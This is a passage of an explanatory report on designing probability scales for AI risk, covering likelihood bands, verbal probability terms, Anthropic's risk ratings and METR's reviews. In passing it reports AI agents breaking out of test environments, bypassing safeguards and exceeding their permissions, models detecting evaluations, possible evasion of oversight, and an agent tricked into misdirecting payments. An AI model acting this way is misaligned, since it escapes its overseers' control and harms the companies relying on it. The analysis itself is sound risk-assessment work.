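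The length of the period matters in the same way. The UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats change faster. A 5% chance is about 1% a year when spread over five years, but about 2.5% a year over two. A cyberattack can therefore be about 2.5 times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same likelihood score.

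Developers replace AI models so often that even two years is a long period over which to estimate likelihood. A one-year period is easier to defend, with a new assessment whenever the model changes substantially. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise suggest reassessing risks after major model updates and when new exploits are discovered.

### Stating the assumed safeguards and deployment

An estimate for a model with no internet access does not apply to the same model with a web browser. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a framework in which assessors record the exact version, the period and the assumed safeguards. They also record whether the estimate covers a single build or a whole product line, including future versions.

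A stated assumption, such as that an agent will stay offline, may still be false. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that agents have already broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a year if it stays offline, and a 1-in-10 chance if it gets online. If there is a 2% chance that it gets online, the overall probability is 0.98 × 1/5,000 + 0.02 × 1/10, or about 1 in 455. That is about 11 times the offline figure and one band higher.

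Assessors should decide whether the event they are estimating includes the failure of safeguards. It should for a release decision, because the public bears the risk whether or not the safeguards work. A second estimate that assumes the safeguards work is also useful, because the difference between the two shows how much the likelihood depends on them.

### The likelihood levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*

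Wisakanto and colleagues offer a ready-made scale with nine likelihood levels, from LL-8 (most likely) to LL-0 (least likely), and illustrate each level with two examples. The table shows one example for each level alongside its actual odds, assuming five-card poker hands.

| Level | Range | Reference example | Actual odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | A six on one die | 1 in 6 |
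| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 (LL-6) |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 (LL-4) |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush | About 1 in 72,000 (LL-4) |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 (LL-5) |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush | 1 in 649,740 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 |
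| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hits Earth in a given year | No exact odds |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine | Impossible |

Four of these examples are in the wrong level. The three double sixes are off by two levels, and the more common of the two poker hands is in the rarer level. These errors would be quick to fix, but until they are, an assessor who trusts the examples over the stated ranges could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

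A more serious problem is that the scale is inconsistent about the unit of exposure. In its notes, "1 in 10" means a 10% probability per attempt, but assessors are instructed to estimate the probability that the harm occurs within the assessment period. Suppose each attempt to misuse a model has a 1-in-2-million chance of succeeding and people make 100,000 attempts a year. The risk per attempt is LL-2, but the chance of at least one success in the year is 4.9%, which is LL-7.

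The examples also use different units. The odds of a die roll are per attempt, those of the asteroid are per year for the whole planet, and those of lightning striking a random person are per person per year. Lightning is in LL-2, but at those odds it would strike 800 to 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people every year. For AI risks, assessors should follow the instructions and estimate likelihood over the assessment period, because a release decision depends on the total harm, not the harm per attempt.

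The scale has a gap of four orders of magnitude near the bottom, between 1 in 100 million, where LL-1 ends, and 1 in 1 trillion, where LL-0 starts. Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion falls in this gap. An assessor with an estimate in this range would have to round it up to LL-1 or down to LL-0. The choice matters because the framework gives every LL-0 event its lowest risk rating, however severe the harm.

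### Whether dice and poker help

Comparisons to games of chance can help readers understand a finished estimate, since someone with no feel for "1 in 6" has probably rolled a die. They help much less in making the estimate, because an assessor needs some idea of how likely a cyberattack is before matching it to a poker hand. The odds of a royal flush can be calculated from the cards in the deck, but there is no comparable way to calculate the odds of an unprecedented event.

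Wisakanto and colleagues intend the examples to make assessors more consistent, but they acknowledge that people have trouble telling low probabilities apart and may anchor on the examples. Experts who reviewed the framework suggested calibration exercises before an assessment. If these use questions with known answers, they would at least show assessors how far off their judgements tend to be.

Expected counts would probably make better reference points. "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year" means that if 1,000 companies used the system for a year, between one and ten would be expected to suffer the event. An assessor can compare that with known numbers of data breaches or software outages. The comparison may still be poor if AI failures have different causes, but others can examine and challenge it.

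### The UK National Risk Register

The British government uses a narrower scale with narrower bands. The current edition, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July. The accompanying guide, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives these likelihood scores:

| Score | Probability over the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
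| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each of the three middle bands spans a factor of five. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the scale as logarithmic, and its experiments suggest that this is harder to see when the bands are simply labelled 1 to 5. The register covers 95 risks, including linked scenarios, and the pandemic scenario scores 4.

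The scale suits the register because planners need to know which emergencies to prepare for in the next few years, and they can draw on records for many of these, such as floods and power cuts. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes an earlier edition of the register, says that departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate a percentage and then convert it to a score.

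AI mostly falls outside this scale. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The 2026 guide keeps AI in that category but also mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

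The UK government assesses chronic risks separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of them, including the effects of AI, and uses workshops and scenarios about possible futures on the grounds that probabilistic assessment is less effective for risks that are "systemic and enduring". This is reasonable for a gradual change such as growing dependence on AI, which has no specific date. It is a weaker reason for leaving out sudden incidents, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers, because an assessor could define these and place them in a band like any other accident.

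### Choosing the width and boundaries

Wide bands are easier to defend because the true value is more likely to be inside them, but readers learn less from them. The table compares three widths. The third column assumes that boundaries are equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale.

| Width of each band | Bands needed from 1 in 1 million to 1 | Chance that estimates a factor of 3 apart fall in different bands | Expected yearly loss from a $100 million event in a band starting at 1% |
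|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 5 | 9 | 68% | $1 million to $5 million |
| Factor of 10 | 6 | 48% | $1 million to $10 million |
| Factor of 100 | 3 | 24% | $1 million to $100 million |

If each band spans a factor of five, two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three will usually choose different bands and may argue at length about a difference that neither can justify. They will usually agree if each band spans a factor of 100, but the result is much less useful to a manager deciding how much to spend on safeguards. A factor of ten is a sensible default for new AI risks, though the UK's narrower bands make more sense where records exist.

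A designer should choose the boundaries of the bands as carefully as their width. People often give round estimates such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, which fall exactly on the boundaries of a factor-of-ten scale. In the likelihood levels above, 1 in 10 is the boundary between LL-7 and LL-8. A designer can add a rule, such as placing these values in the higher band, or move the boundaries to 3%, 0.3% and so on, so that round estimates fall near the middle of a band. But if a company's risk limit is also a round number, moving the boundaries puts acceptable and unacceptable risks in the same band. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, for example, that band would run from 0.03% to 0.3%.

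Assessors should also record the probability estimate along with the band, because nobody can reliably convert a band from one scale to another without it. On the factor-of-ten scale, for example, probabilities of 2% and 7% share a level and 20% falls in a different one. The British scale gives 7% and 20% the same score and 2% a different one.

### The lowest and highest bands

A bottom band with no lower limit can group together risks with vastly different likelihoods. The UK's lowest score covers both 1 in 600 and 1 in 600 million. For an event that would kill a million people, the first implies about 1,700 expected deaths and the second far less than one. Planners who wouldn't prepare for either can ignore the difference, but an AI developer has to consider it when deciding whether to release a model that could cause such an event.

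Adding more bands at the bottom helps only if assessors have evidence to choose between them. As with untested software, a low number may reflect the assessor's confidence more than data. A designer should stop at the lowest probability that the available evidence could support and label the last band "below" that figure. Events that are impossible by design need their own category, as in the US military standard. LL-0 combines impossible events with very unlikely ones, though an assessor needs a different kind of argument for each.

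At the other end, LL-8 covers everything from 10% to 100%. A 10% chance of a serious incident is a reason to take precautions, but a 90% chance means the incident is likely and is probably a reason to stop the release. A logarithmic scale of probability places the two close together because 90% is only nine times 10%. Their odds, 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, differ by a factor of 81. Factor-of-ten steps in the odds, starting from 10%, would put further boundaries at about 53% and 92%.

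The UK register has a similar problem. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the 2023 edition gave a single score to all probabilities above 25% and described its risks as all relatively unlikely. That may be true of national emergencies, but not of misbehavior by AI agents, which caused several incidents in one summer.

### A scale for agents that exceed their permissions

The following scale applies these choices to one hazard. The event is a company's AI agent taking an action that its written permissions don't allow and that causes at least $1 million in losses. An investigator who has the agent's logs and doesn't work for the developer decides whether this happened. The exposure unit is one company running about 100,000 agent tasks over one year. The estimate is for a named model version that has internet access and needs user approval for payments and deletions. It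 includes cases in which users approve without reading or an outsider tricks the agent.

| Band | Probability per company per year | Companies affected among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 to 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 50 to 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 500 to 2,500 |
| 6 | 1 in 2 or more | 2,500 or more |

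Estimates exactly on a boundary go in the higher band, so that nobody can lower a rating by rounding.

The $1 million minimum excludes trivial mistakes but should still leave enough cases to check the estimates against, which a $100 million minimum probably would not. The scale counts cases where an outsider tricks the agent, because the company loses the money either way and the investigator may not be able to tell the causes apart.

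The scale uses the chance per company because, if it used the chance across all companies, almost every widely used agent would be in the top band. If 5,000 companies each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance of at least one case somewhere would be over 99%. The definition includes the number of tasks because a company that runs ten times as many gives the agent ten times as many chances to fail. One year is short enough that the model may not change much, and a major update would require a new estimate.

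The bands are a factor of ten wide because assessors will rarely have grounds for anything finer. The exception is the split at 1 in 2, which separates companies that should prepare for a case from those that should expect one. Assessors can compare the last column with incident records. Its figures are averages, but a faulty update could affect hundreds of companies at once, so the developer should estimate that event separately.

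The lowest boundary is 1 in 10,000 because a successful product could eventually provide evidence for it. Showing at 95% confidence that the probability is lower would take about 30,000 company-years without a case, or six years for 5,000 companies. One year without a case at those companies would show only that the probability is below about 6 in 10,000, assuming that investigators would have found every case. That would rule out band 3 and above but wouldn't justify band 1.

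Near misses could justify it sooner. Suppose that in the first year human approvers block 50 forbidden actions that would each have cost at least $1 million, or one for every 100 companies. If tests show that approvers miss 1 in 200 such actions, the estimated probability of a loss is about 1 in 20,000, which is in band 1. If they miss 1 in 20, it is about 1 in 2,000, which is in band 2. This covers only actions that need approval, so the developer would have to estimate losses from all other actions separately and add them. The Cabinet Office says the government will look at how organisations can identify and report near misses. Such reports would give outside assessors some of the same evidence.

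## Attaching words to probability ranges

In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba and reported that it had "a fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that the reviewers had meant odds of about 30 to 70. They expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good", but President Kennedy's officials read it as favourable. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April and lost within three days. Kennedy might have approved the landing anyway, but an official who read "30%" would have known that the reviewers thought it would probably fail.

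A well-designed risk scale can have the same problem. Few people will write "band 2" in a summary for a chief executive. Most will write "unlikely" or "very low", and readers will supply their own numbers unless the writer states the probability range the phrase stands for.

### Sherman Kent's attempt

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had met this problem ten years before the Bay of Pigs. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

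Kent's remedy, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), was a short list of phrases with numbers attached. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12; "probably not" meant about 30%; and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. The list had no phrase for 15%, or for anything between 2% and impossible. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that numbers made judgements look more exact than they were. Kent never got the agencies to adopt the list.

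### The intelligence and climate scales

US intelligence agencies now have an official list of words matched to probability ranges, in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has another.

| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
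| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The two lists use some of the same words for different ranges. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist.

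The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely at once. In 2001 the panel used separate ranges, with "very unlikely" at 1–10%, but it later changed to nested ones. The nested ranges suit a scientist who can show that a probability is below 10% but has no grounds for saying it is above 1%. But a reader who sees "unlikely" can't tell whether the author meant 30% or 3%.

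Both scales are coarse at the low end, where most estimates of catastrophic AI risk fall. A 4% chance and a 1-in-a-million chance are both "very unlikely" in the IPCC's terms. An author could call the second "exceptionally unlikely", but that term also covers 1 in 200. Directive 203 has no term below 1%, so an analyst describing a 1-in-a-million chance has to stretch "remote", which also covers 4%.

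Words can be given narrower ranges than this. European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, "uncommon" for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, "rare" for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "very rare" for anything below that. An AI company could label factor-of-ten bands in the same way. But patients take the words to mean much higher probabilities. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) asked 120 people taking statins how likely they were to get a side effect. Those who read that pancreatitis was "rare" put their chance at 18% on average, and those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, put it at 2.1%. Both groups greatly overestimated the risk, but those given only the word did so by a factor of 450.

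### How readers interpret the words

Psychologists have tested whether publishing a table of probability ranges is enough for readers to interpret the words as intended. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each author had intended. Readers with no guidance gave answers much closer to 50% than the panel meant, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Access to the panel's table made little difference, but answers came closer to the intended ranges when the sentence itself contained the numbers. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson (2014) then compared the two formats among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, and found the same advantage for numbers in the sentence across languages.

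Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of Directive 203 on 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets after each phrase, another could click to open the full table, a third saw the range when they moved the mouse over the phrase, and a control group saw no numbers. Answers matched the directive 32% of the time in the control group and 66% of the time with the range in brackets. The other two formats did not substantially improve agreement, presumably because people who think they already know what "unlikely" means don't look up the range.

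Many of the people who saw "(5–20%)" were probably just copying it back, but a reader who can repeat the intended range has received the message. It is more worrying that a third of the answers still missed the intended range when the numbers were on the page.

Another approach is to choose ranges that fit what people already think the words mean. Emily Ho, Budescu, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel (2015) built such lists from the answers of ordinary readers and small groups of intelligence analysts, and both groups understood these lists better than the official ones. This works less well for rare events, because if readers take "rare" to mean 18%, a list built from their intuitions will have no word for 1 in 10,000.

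Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is worse, so "very unlikely" may mean one thing for a service outage and another for a pandemic. Readers also tend to confuse how probable something is with how good the evidence is, which is why Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Daniel Irwin and Mandel (2023) tested 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and then another 624, and found this confusion among both experts and non-experts. A statement of "low confidence" shifted their best estimate of the probability when it should mainly have widened the range around it.

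So a key in an appendix is not enough. The range has to stand in the sentence, every time the word is used.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates catastrophic risk in words. The table gives its ratings of the risk that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) contributes to a catastrophe. The October 2025 rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was practice for the regular reports that followed.

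| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

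The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives no ranges for these words in its table of findings and uses them loosely. The table rates three of four risks "very low", one of them without qualification, but the sentence underneath describes all four as "low". "Low" therefore includes "very low" here, whereas in the August edition it was the next level up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and that the verdict is therefore "kind of vibey".

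Anthropic did attach a number to severity. The February edition is concerned with sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more. This increase is relative to a baseline that the company doesn't give. A 50% increase adds 5 percentage points if the chance of such a catastrophe is otherwise 1 in 10, but only 0.05 percentage points if it is 1 in 1,000.

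Two entries in the table show how imprecise these words are. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen with Mythos Preview but was still "very low". The same words could have described the risk whether it had risen by a tenth or by a factor of fifty. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the document describing the models and their safety tests. The summary had rated alignment risk "low", while the body had rated it "very low". A reader who noticed the mismatch could not tell which rating was right, because the evidence in the card would have fitted either.

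### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributed the August change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had moved to "low" because it was less certain of them. It had also asked a Claude model to review the draft against internal records, and the model wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

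Raising a rating because of doubt can be sound. Suppose a company thinks the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 if its safety arguments are right and 1 in 200 if they are wrong. With a 1% chance that they are wrong, the overall risk is about 6 in 100,000. If some embarrassing incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk becomes about 5 in 10,000, more than eight times higher, although neither original estimate has changed. Anthropic may have reached its published rating of "low" this way, or it may have kept the same estimate and chosen a more cautious word, which would be closer to the confusion of likelihood with confidence that Irwin and Mandel found.

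The two editions also rate somewhat different events. In February, the sabotage category included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, Anthropic had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and, as Mowshowitz notes, left out innocent mistakes. The August models were also more capable. A narrower event should be less likely if nothing else changes, so the real increase may have been larger than the two words suggest.

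A second rating changed for a much more concrete reason. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later found that its filters for such material had not been running on traffic from outside contractors, about 50,000 people who had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months. In August it corrected the rating upward to "low", The Next Web reports.

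### Multiplying factors rated in words

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more ambitious than its predecessor because it sets out a formula. It defines the risk as expected harm, counting only the catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It then splits naturally arising misalignment into three kinds:

- misalignment the company already knows about
- unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations ("pervasive")
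- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations ("context-dependent")

For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz rightly calls this an accounting identity, since it is true by definition. It is useful only to someone who can estimate the factors.

Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "somewhat likely" means 50% to 70%, then 30% to 50% of the harm is left unprevented. A reader who multiplies this by Directive 203's range for "very unlikely", 5% to 20%, gets a product between 1.5% and 10%. A reader who thinks "very unlikely" must mean something like 1 in 10,000 in a document about catastrophes gets a product between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 20,000. The highest of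 these figures is more than 3,000 times the lowest. Anthropic doesn't rate the remaining factor, the harm that such misalignment would do, in any of its eight headline claims.

The expected harm from the known kind of misalignment is "low", and safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "likely" means at least 66%, as it does for the IPCC, the safeguards cut the risk by a factor of three or more. Whether that makes a "low" risk "very low" depends on how wide the "low" band is and where in it the risk started. On a factor-of-ten scale, a threefold cut moves a risk into the next band about half the time. Anthropic concludes that the combined risk from all three kinds is "very low" before any allowance for doubt, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied, so someone must at some point have made that judgement without the formula.

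The factors also all depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight in secret. Anthropic accepts that many of the later claims would fail if this one did. If a model could hide its misalignment, unknown misalignment would be more probable and prevention less probable. Mowshowitz objects to the rating of "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment because a company that has failed to notice a problem is poorly placed to prevent the harm.

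Mowshowitz finds an apparent inconsistency in Anthropic's risk ratings. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as an insider planting a hidden flaw, as "low". The total risk includes this one, so it can't be smaller. If "low" is a category above "very low", the total was at least "low" from the start, and the company's arguments could not have supported "very low". The most likely defence is that Anthropic used "low" loosely in that claim, as in February's summary, to include "very low". Without ranges, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made an error or just chose its words carelessly. Mowshowitz's own rating would be "medium", which is no better defined.

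### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. Its first review this year covered the separate sabotage report that Anthropic issued for Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about the alignment tests, which might have missed problems because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

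That last piece of evidence is hard to weigh. Alone, five weeks without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 0.6 catastrophes a week, which nobody had proposed. The five weeks are still some evidence of lower risk, because lesser incidents or surprising new abilities would probably have come to light first. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such warnings precede a catastrophe. With a numerical estimate, METR could have shown how much the five weeks changed it, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000, but a rating of "very low" can't show a change like that.

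The second review was harsher. In February, Anthropic had also given a "very low" rating to the risk from models automating research and development, which could speed up technical progress dangerously. METR found that the report did not adequately support this rating. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

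A small survey can't support a very low estimate. If all 15 employees in a survey say that a model can't replace a researcher, the share of all employees who think it can might still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Even a unanimous answer from the whole staff would measure their opinions rather than the probability of catastrophe.

METR has since reviewed two parts of the August edition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they question the method but affirm that the risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers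 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Whenever METR faulted the reasoning, it still endorsed the word used for the risk. The conclusions may be robust, since METR reached them partly by other routes, or the words may just be hard to disagree with. If Anthropic had 1 in 100,000 in mind and METR 1 in 500, both could in good faith agree to "very low but not negligible", as Kent's colleagues agreed to "a serious possibility" with different odds in mind.

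### Why a company might still prefer words

Anthropic has a respectable reason for avoiding numbers. In the August edition, it concedes that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". An exact figure would be false precision, and people would repeat it without its caveats. Changing a single word was enough to prompt the Axios headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A published probability of global catastrophe could do the company more harm, in the press or in a lawsuit.

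The lack of consensus is a good argument against a point estimate but a weak one against a range. People who can't agree on a figure may well agree on limits, and if they can't, readers would want to know that. Using words instead of numbers didn't prevent disagreement at the company either. Its senior staff disputed whether the risk was "low" or "very low", which is a dispute about quantity, and each of them might have meant something different by those terms.

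### What readers could check if ranges were given

Anthropic could write that the risk was "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)" and reserve "very low" for anything below 1 in 10,000. It could also define the event, for instance as a disaster that kills at least a million people and would not have happened without misaligned actions by one of its models. Readers could then use arithmetic to work out much of what is now unclear, though nobody could test the rating by waiting for disasters.

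If the risk from engineered misalignment alone were at least 1 in 10,000, the total could not be "very low", and Mowshowitz's objection would be either right or wrong. Mowshowitz's "medium" would become the claim that the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the two sides could look for the factor on which they differ. METR could report the lowest risk it thought the staff survey supported, such as 1 in 20, and say that its own tests justified going lower. The ranges still wouldn't show April's rise within "very low", because that lowest band has no lower limit, so the company would need to give its rough estimate along with the range.

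Ranges on the separate factors would be even more useful, because some of them concern events that happen often enough to count. For example, instead of claiming that harm is "likely to be mitigated", the company could write that it would catch 95% of serious unauthorised actions within a week. Outsiders could then compare that figure with the record. If ten such actions came to light in a year and the company had missed three of them for longer than a week, the 95% figure would be doubtful, since a true catch rate of 95% would produce three or more misses in ten only about 1% of the time. The same record would still be consistent with "likely", because the company caught seven of the ten within a week.

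Anthropic ran a similar check on the contractors' unfiltered traffic and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search would have caught every case, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 6 in 100,000 people with that kind of access misuse it over such a period. The search may have missed something, and determined attackers would be a different population. Still, the figure has an exposure unit and comes from evidence the company already had, and another developer with the same gap in its filters could compare its own record with it.

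## Making an order-of-magnitude estimate

Before a company can rate a risk as "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)", someone has to estimate its probability. For a new AI system, that usually means making a Fermi estimate by multiplying guessed factors. The result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and most of the error tends to come from the factor the assessor knows least about.

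### The procedure

1. State the event, the exposure unit, the period and the safeguards assumed.
2. Find a base rate, which is how often the event, or the nearest thing to it, has happened in the past.
3. Split the event into factors that multiply together. Each factor after the first has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened.
4. Give each factor a best guess and a range.
5. Multiply the best guesses by adding their logarithms, and combine the ranges.
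6. Check the answer by a second route that uses different evidence.

The base-10 logarithms of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are −2 and −3. These add to −5, so the product of the two probabilities is 1 in 100,000. A calculator can multiply the probabilities directly, but logarithms make it easier to track errors that are factors, such as "three times too high".

The hardest choice is how far to split the estimate into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that narrow questions are easier to answer. But splitting forces experts to name particular pathways, so they leave out others that a broad judgement might have covered. Two experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, and their combined numbers may then not describe any situation that could occur. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when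 there are data on its outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it. For example, if a bank knows that it recovers 70% of mistaken transfers, the assessor should use that figure instead of modeling how the bank recovers the money.

### A worked example with good data

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company lets an AI agent propose payments to suppliers, and an employee approves each one. The event to estimate is that the company permanently loses at least $100,000 in one incident within one year because the agent sent money to the wrong account.

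When clerks did this work, a trade association recorded three such losses in 500 company-years, a base rate of 0.6% a year. If the estimate for the agent is a hundred times higher or lower, the assessor should be able to explain why.

| Factor | Evidence | Best guess | Typical error (factor) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments proposed in a year | The company's plans | 120,000 | 1.1 | 5.08 |
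| Share with the wrong account | 12 found in a review of 30,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 1.3 | −3.40 |
| Share of those worth at least $100,000 | 2% of all invoices are that large | 2% | 2 | −1.70 |
| Share of those the approver misses | 16 of 200 planted errors | 8% | 1.5 | −1.10 |
| Share of those never recovered | 15 of 50 past mistaken transfers | 30% | 1.2 | −0.52 |
| Product | | 0.023 a year | 2.4 | −1.64 |

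The answer is about a 2.3% chance a year. A typical error of 2 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the best guess. To combine the errors, the assessor takes the logarithm of each, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root. That gives 0.38, the logarithm of 2.4, so the yearly chance probably lies between about 1% and 5.5%.

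Almost two-thirds of the combined variance comes from the third factor. The company knows how many of its invoices are large, but not whether the agent makes more or fewer mistakes on them. If a review of large invoices cut the third factor's error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4, the error in the product would fall from a factor of 2.4 to 1.9. Refining the estimate of the recovery rate would barely change it.

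For the second route, the assessor asks an insurer, which has paid six claims of this kind in a year among 400 companies with similar agents. That is 1.5% a year, close to the first route's 2.3%. The agreement is reassuring because the insurer's figure doesn't depend on the company's own tests.

The insurer's files also include a kind of loss missing from the table. In one claim, a fraudster persuaded the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and forty payments of $3,000 went to the wrong account before anyone noticed. The assessor puts the chance of this at 0.5% a year and adds it because it is a separate route to the same loss, which brings the total to 2.8%.

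### How errors grow when factors multiply

Few AI risks have evidence this good. Suppose an assessor has to guess four factors and multiply them, and each guess has a standard deviation of a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a log scale, the product's standard deviation is √4 = 2 times that of each guess, which makes it a factor of 3² = 9. If the estimate is 1 in 1,000, there is then about a two-thirds chance that the true probability is between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 111.

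Another assessor might place each of the four factors in a tenfold band, then multiply the lower ends together and the upper ends together. If each factor lies between 1 in 10 and 1, the product lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1, a range of four orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the end points is right for someone who needs limits that hold in every case, or who knows nothing about how the errors are related. If the errors are independent and each true value is certainly inside its band, this gives a wider range than the one where the answer probably lies. If all positions within a band are also equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 2.2 orders of magnitude. The product falls in the bottom order of magnitude only if all four factors are low together, which has a 1 in 24 chance.

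But assessors can rarely be certain that a factor is inside its band. If each factor's standard deviation is threefold, a band centred on the best guess contains the true value only about 70% of the time. The 95% range for the product is then about 3.7 orders of magnitude, nearly as wide as the range calculated from the end points.

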